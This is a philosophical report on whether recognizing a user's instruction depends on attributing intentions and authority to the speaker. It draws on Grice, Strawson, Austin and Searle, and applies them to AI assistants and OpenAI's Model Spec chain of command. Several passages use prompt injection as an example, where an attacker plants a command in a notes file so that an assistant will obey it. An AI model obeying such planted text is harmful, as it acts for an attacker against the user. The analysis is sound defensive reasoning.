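# Whether recognizing a user's instruction depends on attributing intentions to the user

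## The question and the ideas it needs

An instruction is an utterance that directs its hearer to do something. It can be an order, a request or a standing direction, and it can be typed into a chat window. Following an instruction means doing what someone says to do because they said it. Philosophers of language have argued since the middle of the twentieth century about what makes a string of words an order or a request, and in particular about whether the hearer has to work out what the speaker intends. The dispute now has practical importance for AI assistants, programs that answer questions and also act for their users by editing files, sending mail and running other software. Some researchers hope that an AI that sticks to its instructions will be safer than one that tries to serve everything people value. Whether they are right depends partly on what it takes to recognize an instruction.

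Suppose an assistant has access to a user's files and mail, and the user types "Clear out the old reports before Friday." The assistant should treat this as an instruction. Later that day, it finds the same sentence in a notes file it opens while looking for something else. It also reads the sentence in a manager's email to a colleague, which the user has pasted into the chat to ask whether the tone is too sharp. Finally, a character says it in a short story the user wants proofread. The assistant would be making a serious mistake if it began deleting reports when it read that line in the story, even though the wording is the same as the user's instruction.

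So the words alone cannot explain why only the typed sentence is an instruction to the assistant. The manager's email contains a real instruction, but it is addressed to someone else. The story depicts an instruction without giving one. The line in the notes file is harder to classify. Its author may have written it as a reminder to herself or a direction to her staff, or an attacker may have planted it in the hope that an AI would obey it, which security researchers call prompt injection. The assistant should not act on a planted line, even though the attacker intends it to.

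### Noticing, interpreting, judging the source

The example involves three tasks that can go wrong separately: recognizing whether something is an instruction, working out what it asks for, and judging whether its source may give it. The assistant that acts on the short story fails at the first task. The one that acts on the planted line may have recognized and interpreted it correctly, since the line is an instruction that the attacker aimed at the assistant. Its mistake is in judging whether the attacker may give it instructions.

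Interpretation can fail even when everything else is in order. "Clear out" might mean delete, archive or move to another drive, and the user has not said how old a report must be to count as old. In a version of its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gives a similar case: a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To avoid such results, a hearer draws on more than vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists, among the facts that bear on interpretation, who is speaking, when and where, and what the speaker intends. The time of typing determines which Friday the user has in mind. What the user wants done with the reports is a different sort of fact. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the October 2026 Model Spec in which OpenAI warns equally against a model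 that follows instructions only literally and one that privately decides what a person "really" wants.

OpenAI's 2025 text ranks instructions by their source. Every message reaches the model with a label for its role: system (from OpenAI), developer (from the firm that built the application), user, assistant or tool. The model looks for candidate instructions in the unquoted plain text of system, developer and user messages, and each candidate has the authority of the message that contains it. Quoted text, images and tool outputs have no authority by default, but someone higher in the ranking can delegate it to them. When the user adds "do whatever the manager's email asks," the assistant has to follow the pasted text, even though the manager's intentions have not changed. According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 revision left this chain of command fundamentally the same.

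Much of the scheme depends on a message's position. The application sets the role label from outside, and OpenAI notes that an assistant inside a developer's software cannot determine whether a separate user exists. But the user role is also a catch-all for data that someone wants to supply, so the label doesn't settle which of the words under it are instructions. The model must also set aside an instruction that it suspects is a mistake, and respect the implied intent behind higher-ranking instructions as well as their wording. These requirements look much more like reasoning about what somebody wanted.

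### Meaning, force and authority

Philosophers distinguish sentence meaning, which the words have by the rules of the language, from speaker meaning, which is what a speaker means by an utterance on a particular occasion. At the dinner table, the sentence meaning of "Can you pass the salt?" is a question about someone's abilities, but the speaker means it as a request for the salt. People can also mean something without using a sentence. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication*, a woman who is asked how she feels pulls a bottle of aspirin out of her handbag, meaning that she is unwell. Similarly, the user in the office could type "The old reports are still here" and mean that the assistant should clear them out.

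Illocutionary force is what a speaker does in saying something, such as ordering, requesting, warning or asserting. The term comes from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin. "You'll be more punctual in the future," an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, may be a prediction, a command or a threat, and a listener can understand every word without knowing which. Grammar does not determine the force either. Someone who overhears "clear out the old reports before Friday" may have caught the end of "We usually clear out the old reports before Friday," which describes a habit rather than giving an instruction. Harris, Fogal and Moss, in *Speech Acts*, note that a speaker can use "He should be here by now" to make an assertion, send someone to fetch the latecomer, assign blame, complain or act a part in a play. They take the field's central question to be what makes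 an utterance one kind of act rather than another.

Instructions share a feature that philosophers call direction of fit. In an example that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe, a woman sends her husband shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. At the checkout the two lists match, but the husband has to make his cart fit his list, while the detective has to make his list fit the cart. The user's sentence is like the husband's list because, if the reports are still there on Friday, the mistake is in what the assistant did, not in the sentence. A log entry recording that someone cleared out the reports is like the detective's list.

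Orders and requests both aim to get the hearer to act. According to John Searle and Daniel Vanderveken's analysis, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they differ because a person who commands does so as someone in a position of authority. The manager's email to a subordinate is an order, but the same email from a peer would be a request, which the recipient could decline without insubordination.

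A person has authority when the fact that they gave a directive is itself a reason to follow it. It is easy to confuse authority with having good reasons for a directive. If a passer-by shouts "Leave the building!" and there is smoke on the stairs, the smoke is the reason to leave. In a fire drill there is no smoke, and people leave because the fire marshal told them to. An AI system's principal is a person or body whose instructions it should follow. An assistant may have several principals with unequal authority, as in OpenAI's ranking.

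Austin called the circumstances that must hold for a speech act to succeed its felicity conditions. The speaker's authority is often one of them. A bystander who declares an ocean liner the *Noam Chomsky* has not named it, because nobody gave him the power to do so. The speaker must also be in a fit state to perform the act, so a person who mutters "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" while asleep has made no promise. Uptake is the hearer's understanding of what an utterance means and what force it has. A user who types an instruction into a frozen window gets no uptake.

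### Theory of mind, world models and ontological shift

Theory of mind is the ability to represent what others believe, want and intend. A user might tell an assistant to "clear out" a folder of reports while believing that last night's backup succeeded, when the system log shows that it failed. Representing that mistaken belief gives the assistant grounds to ask before it deletes anything, which it would lack if it could represent only the state of the disk.

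A communicative intention is an intention to produce a response in a hearer partly through the hearer's recognition of that intention. A user who asks a colleague to tidy up a full disk has a communicative intention. If the user instead leaves a "disk full" warning open on a shared screen, hoping the colleague will tidy up without suspecting a hint, the intention is not communicative, because the user does not want it to be recognized. Paul Grice explained speaker meaning in terms of communicative intentions, and Peter Strawson extended the explanation to illocutionary force.

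A world model is a system's internal representation of what exists and how it behaves. The assistant's world model might contain files, folders, a calendar and several people. The model's contents change constantly as the system learns, and these changes, such as a new file appearing or a colleague leaving, are usually harmless. An ontological shift is a change in the basic categories, after which an old concept may no longer match anything in the model.

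When a science changes its categories, some concepts can stop referring to anything while others survive. Chemists in the eighteenth century explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston. The chemistry that replaced theirs explained burning by combination with oxygen and had no place for phlogiston, so an instruction to keep the phlogiston inside the jar would no longer have referred to anything. The same revolution also changed what chemists thought about water, which turned out to be a compound and not an element, but an instruction to keep the water inside the jar would still have made sense.

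### The argument under examination

This report considers two competing design aims for AI systems. The first, the instruction-following target, is that a system should do what its principal tells it to, as the principal means it. The second, full human values, covers everything people care about. Following instructions is attractive partly because it seems to require much less of the designer, who only has to get the system to do as its principal says and need not write down what makes a life go well. There is a four-step argument against this view.

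1. Recognizing an instruction requires attributing an intention to the speaker and authority to the source.
2. Intention and authority are theory-of-mind concepts.
3. Theory-of-mind concepts are as liable to lose their reference under an ontological shift as the concepts in human values.
4. So the instruction-following target is no sturdier than full human values.

Step 1 could be a claim about what an instruction is or about how a hearer detects one. On the first reading, an utterance counts as an instruction only because somebody with the right standing meant it that way. On the second, a hearer can pick out instructions only by thinking about intentions and standing. The first claim could be true even if the second is false. For example, a coin is genuine because a mint struck it, but a vending machine accepts coins by weight and diameter, without any information about mints.

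Even philosophers who define meaning by intentions allow for this gap. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a distinction between constitutive and epistemic aspects of speaker meaning. When Anne says "I know where the keys are," her intention determines what she means, and her listener works out what she means from the familiar sentence. Bart Geurts and Paula Rubio-Fernandez make a related point using the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the task a system performs and the procedure it uses. A machine can work out two times two by multiplying, or by adding two and two. They read Grice's theory as specifying the task, which is to map utterances to interpretations, and leaving the procedure open. In principle, then, an assistant could sort utterances exactly as an intention-based theory requires without representing any intentions.

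This may help the defender of instruction-following less than it seems to. An assistant that detects instructions by their position in the user's message can keep doing so whatever happens to its concept of intention. But position is only a proxy, and text can be in the right position without being an instruction, just as a slug can have the right weight for the vending machine without being a coin. The instruction-following target also includes the words "as the principal means it." If designers want the system to honor that clause, the principal's intention is part of the aim, however the system detects instructions.

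Step 2 applies more easily to intention than to authority, because the user's desire to have the reports deleted is a fact about the user's mind, while their authority to order the deletion depends at least partly on official positions, contracts and account permissions.

Step 3 needs separate support because it concerns what happens to concepts when a world model changes, which no theory of language settles. A person could accept both earlier steps and still think that the concept of intention will survive such a change, as the concept of water did. Step 3 must also establish that the concept of intention is as likely to fail as concepts such as fairness or dignity, not just that it might fail. Otherwise, it doesn't follow that instructions are no sturdier than those concepts.

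Designers have a practical interest in the answer because their systems increasingly act without a person checking each step. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI observes that the consequences of ambiguity become more serious as models become more capable and agentic. OpenAI warns that a model that mistakes an untrusted instruction for an authoritative one may violate the intent of developers and users. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI also asks that models understand human intentions and values, not just interpret the specific instructions they receive.

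Harris and colleagues sort theories of speech acts into five families, according to whether they explain speech acts mainly by convention, intention, the mental state that the speaker expresses, function or norms. Three of these bear most directly on step 1. Intentionalism holds that the speaker's communicative intentions define communicative acts such as requests. Conventionalism holds that social or linguistic conventions define them. Functionalism, as applied to signals, holds that a signal's force comes from the effect for which evolution or learning selected it, whatever anyone intends. The disagreement about step 3 is over whether the concepts behind instructions would survive a change of world model better than human values would, or whether both would fail in the same places.

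## The view that recognizing an instruction means recognizing an intention

Intentionalists have a simple account of why "Clear out the old reports before Friday" is an instruction to the assistant in one place and not in another. They say it depends on what the speaker intends a particular hearer to do and recognize. The user who types it wants the assistant to clear out the reports and to recognize that the user wants this. The manager wants the same of a colleague, while the author of the short story has no such intention toward anyone.

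### Grice's three intentions

In *Meaning* (1957), Grice first considered whether a trained response could explain meaning. C. L. Stevenson had proposed, roughly, that a sign has meaning if conditioning has made speakers tend to produce it when they have some attitude, and hearers tend to form some attitude in response. Grice's counterexample was putting on a tail coat. People do this when they think they are going to a dance, and onlookers have learned to infer this, but a man who puts on a tail coat isn't telling anyone where he is going. Stevenson had required that the conditioning come from the sign's use in communication. Grice thought this made the theory circular, because communication was the thing to be explained.

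He also complained that such a theory could at best explain what a sign usually means, and left out what a particular speaker means by it on a particular occasion. This complaint matters more for instructions, because a response trained to the words "clear out" would be the same whether the user means delete or archive, unless something else about the two occasions also affected it.

On Grice's own analysis, to mean something by an utterance is to make it with a communicative intention. Packed into this are three intentions, which for the typed sentence are:

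1. The user intends the sentence to get the assistant to clear out the reports.
2. The user intends the assistant to recognize that the user is trying to get it to do this.
3. The user intends that recognition to be the assistant's reason, or part of its reason, for clearing out the reports.

Grice defends the third clause with the example of a greedy man he wants to leave his room. If Grice throws a pound note out of the window, the man will go after it. The man may realize that Grice wants him to leave, but that isn't why he goes, and throwing the note doesn't mean "go." If Grice instead points to the door or gives the man a little push, he relies on the man to recognize what he wants, so the gesture means something. Likewise, a policeman can stop a car by standing in its way or by waving, but only the wave tells the driver to stop.

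Grice also holds that recognizing the speaker's intention must give the hearer a reason to respond, and not merely cause the response. He imagines a person who blushes whenever he recognizes that someone is grunting in a special way to make him blush. In Grice's view, the grunt still means nothing, because people can't control whether they blush. On this account, an instruction is addressed to a hearer who could decline to follow it.

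Grice himself noticed that a red traffic light fits the analysis badly. The light means that the traffic is to stop, but it would be odd to say that somebody, such as the city corporation, meant this by the light's changing. He still thought that there was "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions." The standing directions that a company writes once, and that its software delivers at the start of every conversation, are more like the traffic light than the pointing finger.

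### Strawson's fourth intention

Strawson's *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts* (1964) argues that a speaker could have all three intentions without communicating. In his example, one person arranges evidence for another to find. He doesn't specify what the evidence is for, so suppose it is for a leaking roof. Sam makes a damp patch and puts a bucket under it for Ada to find. Ada is watching him do it, and Sam knows this, but she doesn't know that he knows. She will conclude that Sam wants her to believe the roof is leaking, rather than take the bucket itself as a sign of a leak. She will then believe it, because she trusts him not to want this unless it were true.

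Sam has foreseen all of this. He intends Ada to form the belief, to recognize that he wants her to form it, and to form it for that reason, but he hasn't told her anything.

There is a similar case for directives. A host lays a guest's coat by the front door. He knows she can see him in a mirror, but she doesn't realize that he knows. She concludes that he wants her to go and, being polite, leaves for that reason. The host planned all of this, but he has not asked her to leave.

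Strawson's remedy is to require a fourth intention, that the hearer recognize the second one. The host lacks this intention because he is pretending that nobody is looking, so he doesn't want the guest to see that he wants her to notice his aim. In Strawson's summary, the speaker's intention must be wholly overt. This helps to sort attacks on an assistant. An attacker who plants a command in a notes file wants the assistant to recognize it as a command, but one who changes the dates on the reports so that the assistant will judge them old has only deceived it, without giving an instruction.

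Strawson admitted that he had no proof that four intentions were enough, and others soon found cases that seemed to require more. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stephen Schiffer argued for a fifth condition, then replaced the growing list with mutual knowledge, in which each party knows a thing, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Grice preferred to rule out hidden intentions. The regress is a serious problem for a complete definition but matters less to a designer, because few users who want their reports deleted are hiding such layered intentions.

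Strawson also described what the hearer does, which Grice had left out. He suggested that to understand an utterance, the hearer must attribute a complex intention of this kind to the speaker, and that to understand it correctly, the hearer must attribute the intention the speaker actually has. He tentatively identified this understanding with uptake. A colleague who reads the manager's email, sees what the manager wants and refuses has still understood the email.

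Step 1 of the argument about AI needs this version of intentionalism if it is to be a claim about hearers, because Grice's analysis covers only what the user must intend. If Strawson is right, an assistant that clears out the reports when told to, but doesn't attribute any desire to anyone, has complied with the instruction without understanding it.

### Entreaties, requests and orders

The words "Don't go" can be a request, a plea or an order. In each case the speaker wants the hearer to stay and wants the hearer to recognize this, so the intentions described so far can't explain the difference.

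Strawson finds entreaty easy to add to this account. People can hold the same wish lightly or passionately, with confidence or in despair. A person who entreats wants the hearer to recognize both what he wishes for and how strongly, usually hoping that this will make the hearer more likely to stay.

In an order, the speaker still intends the hearer to stay, to recognize this intention and to treat it as a reason for staying. But he also intends the hearer to recognize that the social context applies certain rules or conventions to what he says, and that leaving may have certain consequences. He intends the hearer to recognize this further intention too, and intends the hearer's recognition of the context and consequences to be among the hearer's reasons for staying.

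Strawson says his scheme can accommodate all this only "with some strain." To explain the entreaty, he only had to say more about the speaker's state of mind, but to explain the order he has to bring in rules and penalties. The speaker's intentions may refer to these, but they are not states of the speaker's mind. A hearer who recognizes an order therefore recognizes something about the setting as well as the speaker. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart later built an account of commands around the special kind of reason that authority gives.

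When Strawson considers acts that belong wholly to an institution, such as an umpire giving a batsman out, he gives up the idea that the speaker must want some response beyond being understood. It isn't plausible that the umpire's main aim is to get the batsman to walk back to the pavilion, and it is hard to say exactly who the audience is. Strawson keeps the weaker claim that, to understand an utterance's force, the hearer must always recognize some overt intention directed at an audience.

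People can also give instructions without caring whether they are followed. Strawson mentions speakers whose job is to give instructions and who offer them in a take-it-or-leave-it spirit, and others who only speak for another agency. In Kissine's (2009) *Illocutionary Forces and What Is Said*, a boss orders an employee to write a letter that she really needs. She knows that the employee rarely obeys, and she plans to use the unwritten letter as grounds for firing the employee. She has given an order without intending it to produce the letter. Defining an order by the response the speaker intends therefore seems mistaken.

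### From utterance to force, step by step

Bach and Harnish's *Linguistic Communication and Speech Acts* avoids this difficulty by defining instructions in terms of the attitudes a speaker expresses, which the speaker need not have. To express an attitude is to intend, openly, that the hearer take the utterance as a reason to think the speaker has it. Someone who makes a request expresses a desire that the hearer do something and an intention that the hearer do it because of that desire. Someone who gives an order expresses a belief that the utterance is sufficient reason to act, because of the speaker's authority, and an intention that the hearer act for that reason. An order need not express any desire, and it may be obvious that the speaker doesn't care whether the hearer acts. Kissine's boss expresses an intention that she lacks, so she still gives an order.

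On this definition, authority is first of all something the speaker claims. A hearer can see that a stranger is trying to give her orders, and can attribute to him the belief that he has the authority to do so, without sharing that belief.

Bach and Harnish then set out how the hearer gets from the words to the force. For the user's typed sentence, the steps are:

1. The user is uttering the words "Clear out the old reports before Friday."
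2. By "clear out" the user means "remove," and not "leave," which the phrase can also mean.
3. The user is saying that the assistant is to remove these particular reports before this particular Friday.
4. If speaking literally, the user is directing the assistant to do so.
5. Nothing in the circumstances rules out the literal reading, so the user could be speaking literally.
6. The user is therefore directing the assistant to remove the reports.

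At steps 2 to 5, the hearer relies on what Bach and Harnish call mutual contextual beliefs, which are relevant beliefs that both parties have and that each takes the other to have. The hearer also relies on three general presumptions. People in a linguistic community presume that they share the language, which supports steps 2 and 3. They presume that anyone who says something to someone does so with some recognizable purpose, such as asserting or requesting, which supports step 4. They also presume that a speaker who could be speaking literally is doing so, which takes the hearer from step 5 to step 6.

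When the assistant proofreads the short story, it should suspend the presumption of a purpose. Bach and Harnish point out that a hearer who thinks someone is merely reciting has no reason to look for a further purpose in the words. Similarly, the assistant need only work out what the character's line means, because nobody is using the line to address it.

The scheme also covers implied requests. In one of their examples, a man who has been working in the hot sun comes in and says, "My mouth is parched." The hearer, who is in the kitchen, understands him to mean that his mouth is very dry. She hasn't asked about his mouth, so the remark would be irrelevant if he were only reporting on it. She presumes that it is relevant and infers that he is doing something more. They both believe that people with dry mouths are thirsty and that a drink relieves thirst, so she concludes that he is asking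 for a drink. A hearer who looked only for imperatives would miss the request, because the sentence is a statement and doesn't mention drinks.

Bach and Harnish acknowledge that their scheme gives the pattern of the hearer's inference but doesn't predict which shared beliefs will come to mind, so it can't predict exactly how a given hearer will take a given remark. Most of the difficulty of building a good listener is in getting it to bring the right beliefs to mind.

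### A request that nobody has to label

In all these accounts, the hearer finally classifies the utterance as a request, an order or something else. Cohen and Levesque argued in *Speech Acts and Rationality*, a 1985 paper on computer understanding of language, that this classification is unnecessary. Earlier systems had always identified the user's speech act before responding, although they could have drawn the same inferences without doing so.

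Cohen and Levesque start from a logic of rational action, in which agents have beliefs and goals. They call a goal persistent if the agent won't drop it before coming to believe either that it is satisfied or that it is out of reach. Only one assumption concerns the imperative. If speaker *x* and hearer *y* both know that *y* is paying attention, then after *x* says "do *act*," the following holds:

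`BMB y x (GOAL x (BEL y (GOAL x (P-GOAL y (DONE y act)))))`

BMB stands for one party's belief that both parties mutually believe something, BEL for belief, GOAL for a goal, and P-GOAL for a persistent goal. So *y* thinks they mutually believe that *x* wants *y* to believe that *x* wants *y* to adopt the act as a persistent goal. This expresses in logical notation Grice's idea that the speaker wants the hearer to recognize what the speaker wants.

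The rest follows from general principles about agents. The proof has nine lines, which come down to this:

1. They mutually believe that *x* is sincere, so *x* really does want *y* to take on the act as a persistent goal.
2. People are competent at their own actions. If *y* takes on the goal, *y* will eventually either do the act or decide that it is impossible.
3. No act of this kind is impossible forever, so they mutually believe that *x* wants *y* eventually to do it.
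4. *y* is helpful to *x*, which means that *y* adopts *x*'s goals for *y*'s actions unless *y* has a conflicting goal. So *y* takes on the act as a persistent goal.
5. *y* eventually does it.

"Request" is just Cohen and Levesque's name for a lemma that summarizes the middle of this proof. A hearer can follow the reasoning, or apply the lemma, without having any concept of a request. Cohen and Levesque derive conditions for requesting that John Searle had stipulated, for example that the hearer be able to do the act. They can also explain why "Go jump in the lake" is usually not a request. If both parties know that the lake is freezing, neither believes that the speaker wants the hearer in it. The assumption of sincerity fails, so the derivation stops at its first step.

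Applied to AI, this result implies that an assistant could follow instructions without representing anything as an instruction, so it may not need that concept. It would still need the concepts of belief and goal, because every step attributes beliefs or goals to someone. Even intention is not basic in this logic, which is meant to capture its properties by combining beliefs, goals, acts and commitment.

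The derivation does not account for authority. The hearer acts out of helpfulness, which is defined only in terms of what *y* believes *x* wants *y* to do. A helpful hearer who learned of the same wish from *x*'s diary would act on it too, though a diary entry is not an instruction. An assistant that was helpful in this sense to everyone would obey the attacker's planted line, so a designer would have to decide separately whom the assistant should be helpful to.

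### What the speaker leaves unsaid

A listener who recognizes that someone wants something must still work out what, since the words rarely specify all of it. In *Legal and Political Hermeneutics* (1839), the jurist Francis Lieber considered a housekeeper who hands a servant some money and says, "Fetch some soupmeat." The servant understands without being told that the money is for the meat and is not a present, and that he should go soon, use a convenient butcher, pay a fair price, buy the sort of meat the household usually puts in soup, and bring back the change. Lieber argued that spelling all this out wouldn't help the housekeeper, because each added specification would also need interpretation.

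The servant could follow many instructions by doing what servants in that house always do. But if he knows that the soup is for a guest who doesn't eat beef, and thinks about what the housekeeper is trying to achieve, he will depart from custom and buy something else. Grice makes a similar point about a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire. Because his hearers know what he is trying to do, they know he doesn't want a bicycle pump.

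An example in a remark attached to section 70 of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* is harder for intentionalists. A speaker tells someone to show the children a game, and that person teaches them to gamble with dice. The speaker protests that he didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of excluding dice when he gave the order, and clearly expects the answer no, yet the protest is still fair.

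If intentions determine what the speaker asked for, they can't consist only of what passed through his mind. They must include his broader aims, such as keeping the children innocently amused, which rules out gambling whether or not he thought of it. Grice can accept that, since he never required a conscious plan. He also observes that in very difficult cases, as when a philosopher explains an obscure passage he wrote, a person's later account of what he meant is occasionally more like a decision than a memory. A user who has never considered whether last month's drafts count as "old reports" may be in the same position, and then the assistant would do better to ask, because there is no finished intention to discover.

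### Could a speaker mean anything by any words?

If intention determines what a speaker does with words, it seems that a user could type "Print the invoices" and, just by intending to, instruct the assistant to delete the reports. Searle and others have raised this objection. Harris and colleagues call it the charge of Humpty Dumptyism, after Lewis Carroll's character, who says that his words mean whatever he chooses.

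Intentionalists reply that people can't rationally intend what they believe to be impossible. A user who knows English knows that the assistant won't take "Print the invoices" as an instruction to delete reports, so they can't rationally type it with that aim. Linguistic conventions do restrict what speakers can mean, but they do it through speakers' beliefs about how hearers will understand them.

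This works well for speakers who know the conventions. But on the intentionalist view, someone who wrongly believes that "It's warm in here" is the local way to say that it is cold can use those words to assert that it's cold. Harris and colleagues concede that this is counterintuitive, but point out that a hearer who knew of the mistake would have to interpret the speaker that way for communication to succeed. Hearers do this in ordinary life. Bach and Harnish describe a hearer who is told "The vote was anonymous" and considers whether the speaker means that it was unanimous, and has misunderstood the word or made a slip of the tongue.

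Instructions make the problem more pressing. Suppose a user types "Archive the old reports," thinking that "archive" means "erase." An intentionalist has to say that the user has told the assistant to erase them. But an assistant with no sign of the mistake should archive them, and this is supported by Grice's own rule that we hold speakers to what their words normally convey unless we have good reason not to. So on the intentionalist's view, the assistant ought to do something other than what the user instructed, although nobody has disobeyed. A conventionalist can say more simply that the user gave the wrong instruction. The case gives a designer reason to have the assistant respect the ordinary meaning of words as well as the user's intention, but it doesn't refute intentionalism.

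### Does the analysis demand too much thought?

People understand "Shut the door" at once, and they don't seem to reason about which of the speaker's intentions the speaker wants them to recognize. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a prominent version of this objection to the philosopher Ruth Millikan. In her view, speakers and hearers mostly use language automatically and reason about each other's minds only when they interrupt or exploit that automatic process. She adds that thoughts people could form on reflection but don't use play no direct part in causing what they do. Tests on infants and autistic children have become the main evidence in this dispute.

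Grice had anticipated the complaint. He said he did not want to fill our talk "with armies of complicated psychological occurrences," and argued that we attribute intentions in speech much as we do elsewhere. When a man puts a cigarette in his mouth and then reaches into his pocket, we take him to be looking for a light, without supposing that he first announced this plan to himself. Bart Geurts and Paula Rubio-Fernandez, who read Grice as describing the hearer's task rather than the procedure for carrying it out, add that introspection is poor evidence because people may attribute intentions unconsciously.

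Another reply, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Richard Moore, drops the requirement that the speaker intend the hearer's recognition to serve as a reason. On his view, it is enough that the speaker addresses the hearer properly and the hearer responds partly because she recognizes that someone is addressing her.

Bach and Harnish keep the full inference but let people shorten it. Ordinary speakers need only an intuitive grasp of the concepts involved, and with familiar forms such as "I want you to move over", the hearer can skip steps that precedent has made routine. Similarly, a hearer who has Cohen and Levesque's lemma needs to attend to the nested goals and beliefs only if one of the conditions, such as sincerity, fails. Kissine goes further and treats the assignment of force as automatic. On that account, an utterance has directive force when, given what speaker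 and hearer mutually accept, it gives the hearer a reason to act.

These replies don't all defend the same claim. If Grice was describing only the task, his definition still holds, but the hearer's version of step 1 is no longer supported. Bach and Harnish's reply preserves more of that version, because their hearer still makes an inference, though a compressed one.

Suppose a user says she is rehearsing what she will tell her staff on Monday, and then types "Clear out the old reports before Friday." An assistant that relied only on precedent would start deleting. Millikan could agree that the assistant should think about the speaker's mind here. She disagrees with the intentionalists about ordinary cases, which leaves open what an assistant would need in order to notice that this case isn't ordinary.

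## The view that convention and authority make an instruction

When a manager emails a subordinate "Clear out the old reports before Friday," the subordinate can usually tell that it is an order without considering what the manager is thinking. The message comes from the manager's account, the sentence is an imperative, and dealing with reports is part of the job. Conventionalists hold that such public facts make the message an order and are not just evidence of what the manager intends. In their view, an utterance is an instruction because it follows rules that a community accepts, and it is an order only if those rules also give the speaker authority over the hearer.

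### Austin's conditions

Austin (1962), in *How to Do Things with Words*, started from utterances that do something instead of reporting it. A person who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" isn't describing a bet but making one. The words aren't enough by themselves, since someone who announces a bet after the race is over hasn't made one. Austin listed six conditions for such an act to go smoothly:

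1. There is an accepted procedure with a conventional effect, in which certain people say certain words in certain circumstances.
2. The people and circumstances are the right ones for the procedure.
3. Everyone involved carries it out correctly.
4. Everyone involved carries it out completely.
5. If the procedure is for people with particular thoughts, feelings or intentions, they have them.
6. They later behave as the procedure requires.

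If any of conditions 1 to 4 fails, the act is a misfire, and the speaker hasn't performed it. When a ship's purser conducts a wedding that only the captain may conduct, the couple isn't married. If condition 5 or 6 fails, the speaker has performed the act, but it is defective, which Austin called an abuse. A person who promises to pay without intending to has still promised. In the office, if an intern orders the whole staff to clear out their reports, the order misfires. If a manager sends the same order while hoping that nobody complies, the manager has still given it, and the staff have to carry it out.

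Intentions appear in Austin's list only at condition 5, and an act performed without the required intentions is defective but still counts as performed. For Grice, a speaker who lacks the communicative intention hasn't meant anything.

Austin also had a moral reason for keeping inner acts out of the definition. In Euripides' play, Hippolytus protests that his tongue swore an oath but his heart did not. If promising were an inner act, this would be a good excuse, and it would also work for bigamists and people who refuse to pay their bets. Austin preferred the saying "our word is our bond." A subordinate who has deleted the reports likewise needs protection if the manager later says she never meant the instruction.

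Austin's main example of an order is set on a desert island. One castaway says "Go and pick up wood," and the other answers "I don't take orders from you." A ship's captain could have given this order, but nobody on the island is captain. Austin saw two ways to describe the failure. The speaker may be the wrong person, because only a commander can command, or the procedure may be incomplete, because the hearer must first have made the speaker an authority, for instance by promising to obey. He didn't think the choice mattered much in principle, although he noticed that the second description leads to old disputes about whether government rests on a social contract.

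He insisted that accepting a procedure involves more than generally using it. Anyone may reject a procedure, as a man might reject the code of dueling, though others may then refuse to deal with him. An assistant that learns authority from examples may learn only whose messages people usually obey, and the person whom everyone obeys may have no right to give the order.

Austin acknowledged two limits on his rules. He set aside words that an actor speaks on stage or a poet puts in a poem, calling such uses parasitic on normal ones. This handles the line in the short story only if the assistant already knows it is reading a story. He also admitted that the bare imperative "go" leaves open whether the speaker is ordering, advising or entreating. "I order you to go" makes this clear, but people rarely talk to a colleague or an assistant that way. Austin's account therefore works best for explicit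 and ceremonial instructions, which are rare.

### Searle's conditions for requests

John Searle, who had been Austin's student, tried to state the rules for everyday acts as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared uttering words and performing a speech act to marking an X on a ballot paper and voting. The mark is a vote only because there are rules under which it counts as one. In *Speech Acts* (1969) he gave these conditions for a request:

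- The speaker's words concern a future act of the hearer.
- The hearer is able to do it, and the speaker believes this.
- It isn't obvious to both of them that the hearer would do it anyway.
- The speaker wants the hearer to do it.
- The utterance counts as an attempt to get the hearer to do it.

For orders, Searle added the condition that the speaker must have authority over the hearer. He also changed the last condition, so that an order counts as an attempt to get the hearer to act *in virtue of* that authority. He thought commands probably didn't need the third condition. A sergeant can command soldiers to stand where they were obviously going to stand anyway.

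The condition about wanting is the sincerity condition, and a speaker who fails it has made an insincere request. But the list also mentions what the speaker believes, what is obvious to both parties and what the speaker is attempting. A hearer who had to check every item could look up only the speaker's authority, and would have to reason a good deal about minds to check the rest. Searle's rules explain why an utterance counts as a request, but they don't remove the need for that reasoning.

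### Conventions of language

A more basic problem with treating a request as a ceremony is that requests don't depend on a particular institution. Harris and colleagues point out that people need one to marry or testify, but they can ask a stranger for water on either side of a border. Marriage also varies greatly between societies, while every known human language has a type of clause for request-like acts. This suggests that requesting is common to all humans and that only the means of doing it are conventional.

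Most conventionalists now appeal to the conventions of language instead of social ceremonies. On this view, a person makes a request by producing an utterance that fits the language's conventions for requesting. But the words seldom determine which act the speaker has performed. Harris and colleagues use the example "Can you lend me a hand tomorrow?" The speaker may be asking for help or only finding out who is free. "You" refers to whoever is being addressed, "can" may concern ability or availability, and in a macabre story "a hand" may mean a severed one. The same conventions allow all these uses.

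Ernie Lepore and Matthew Stone answered this objection in *Imagination and Convention* (2015), arguing that critics had underestimated the role of linguistic convention. They drew on theories in which a sentence's meaning includes a rule for updating the shared record of a conversation, and further rules connect each remark to earlier ones. If someone says "I'm moving my piano. Can you lend me a hand tomorrow?", the listener connects the question to the problem of moving the piano and takes it as a request for help. If the speaker instead begins with "I'm just finding out who's free this week," the listener connects the same question to a survey and takes it as a request for information. Lepore and Stone held that these are different conventional readings, and that the listener doesn't have to start with a literal question and then infer a hidden request.

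Some facts about English support the appeal to convention. Adding "please" to "Can you pass the salt?" means it can only be a request, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. "Are you able to pass the salt?" means almost the same as the original but sounds much more like a question about the hearer's physical ability. If listeners inferred the request from the literal meaning alone, the two sentences should work equally well as requests.

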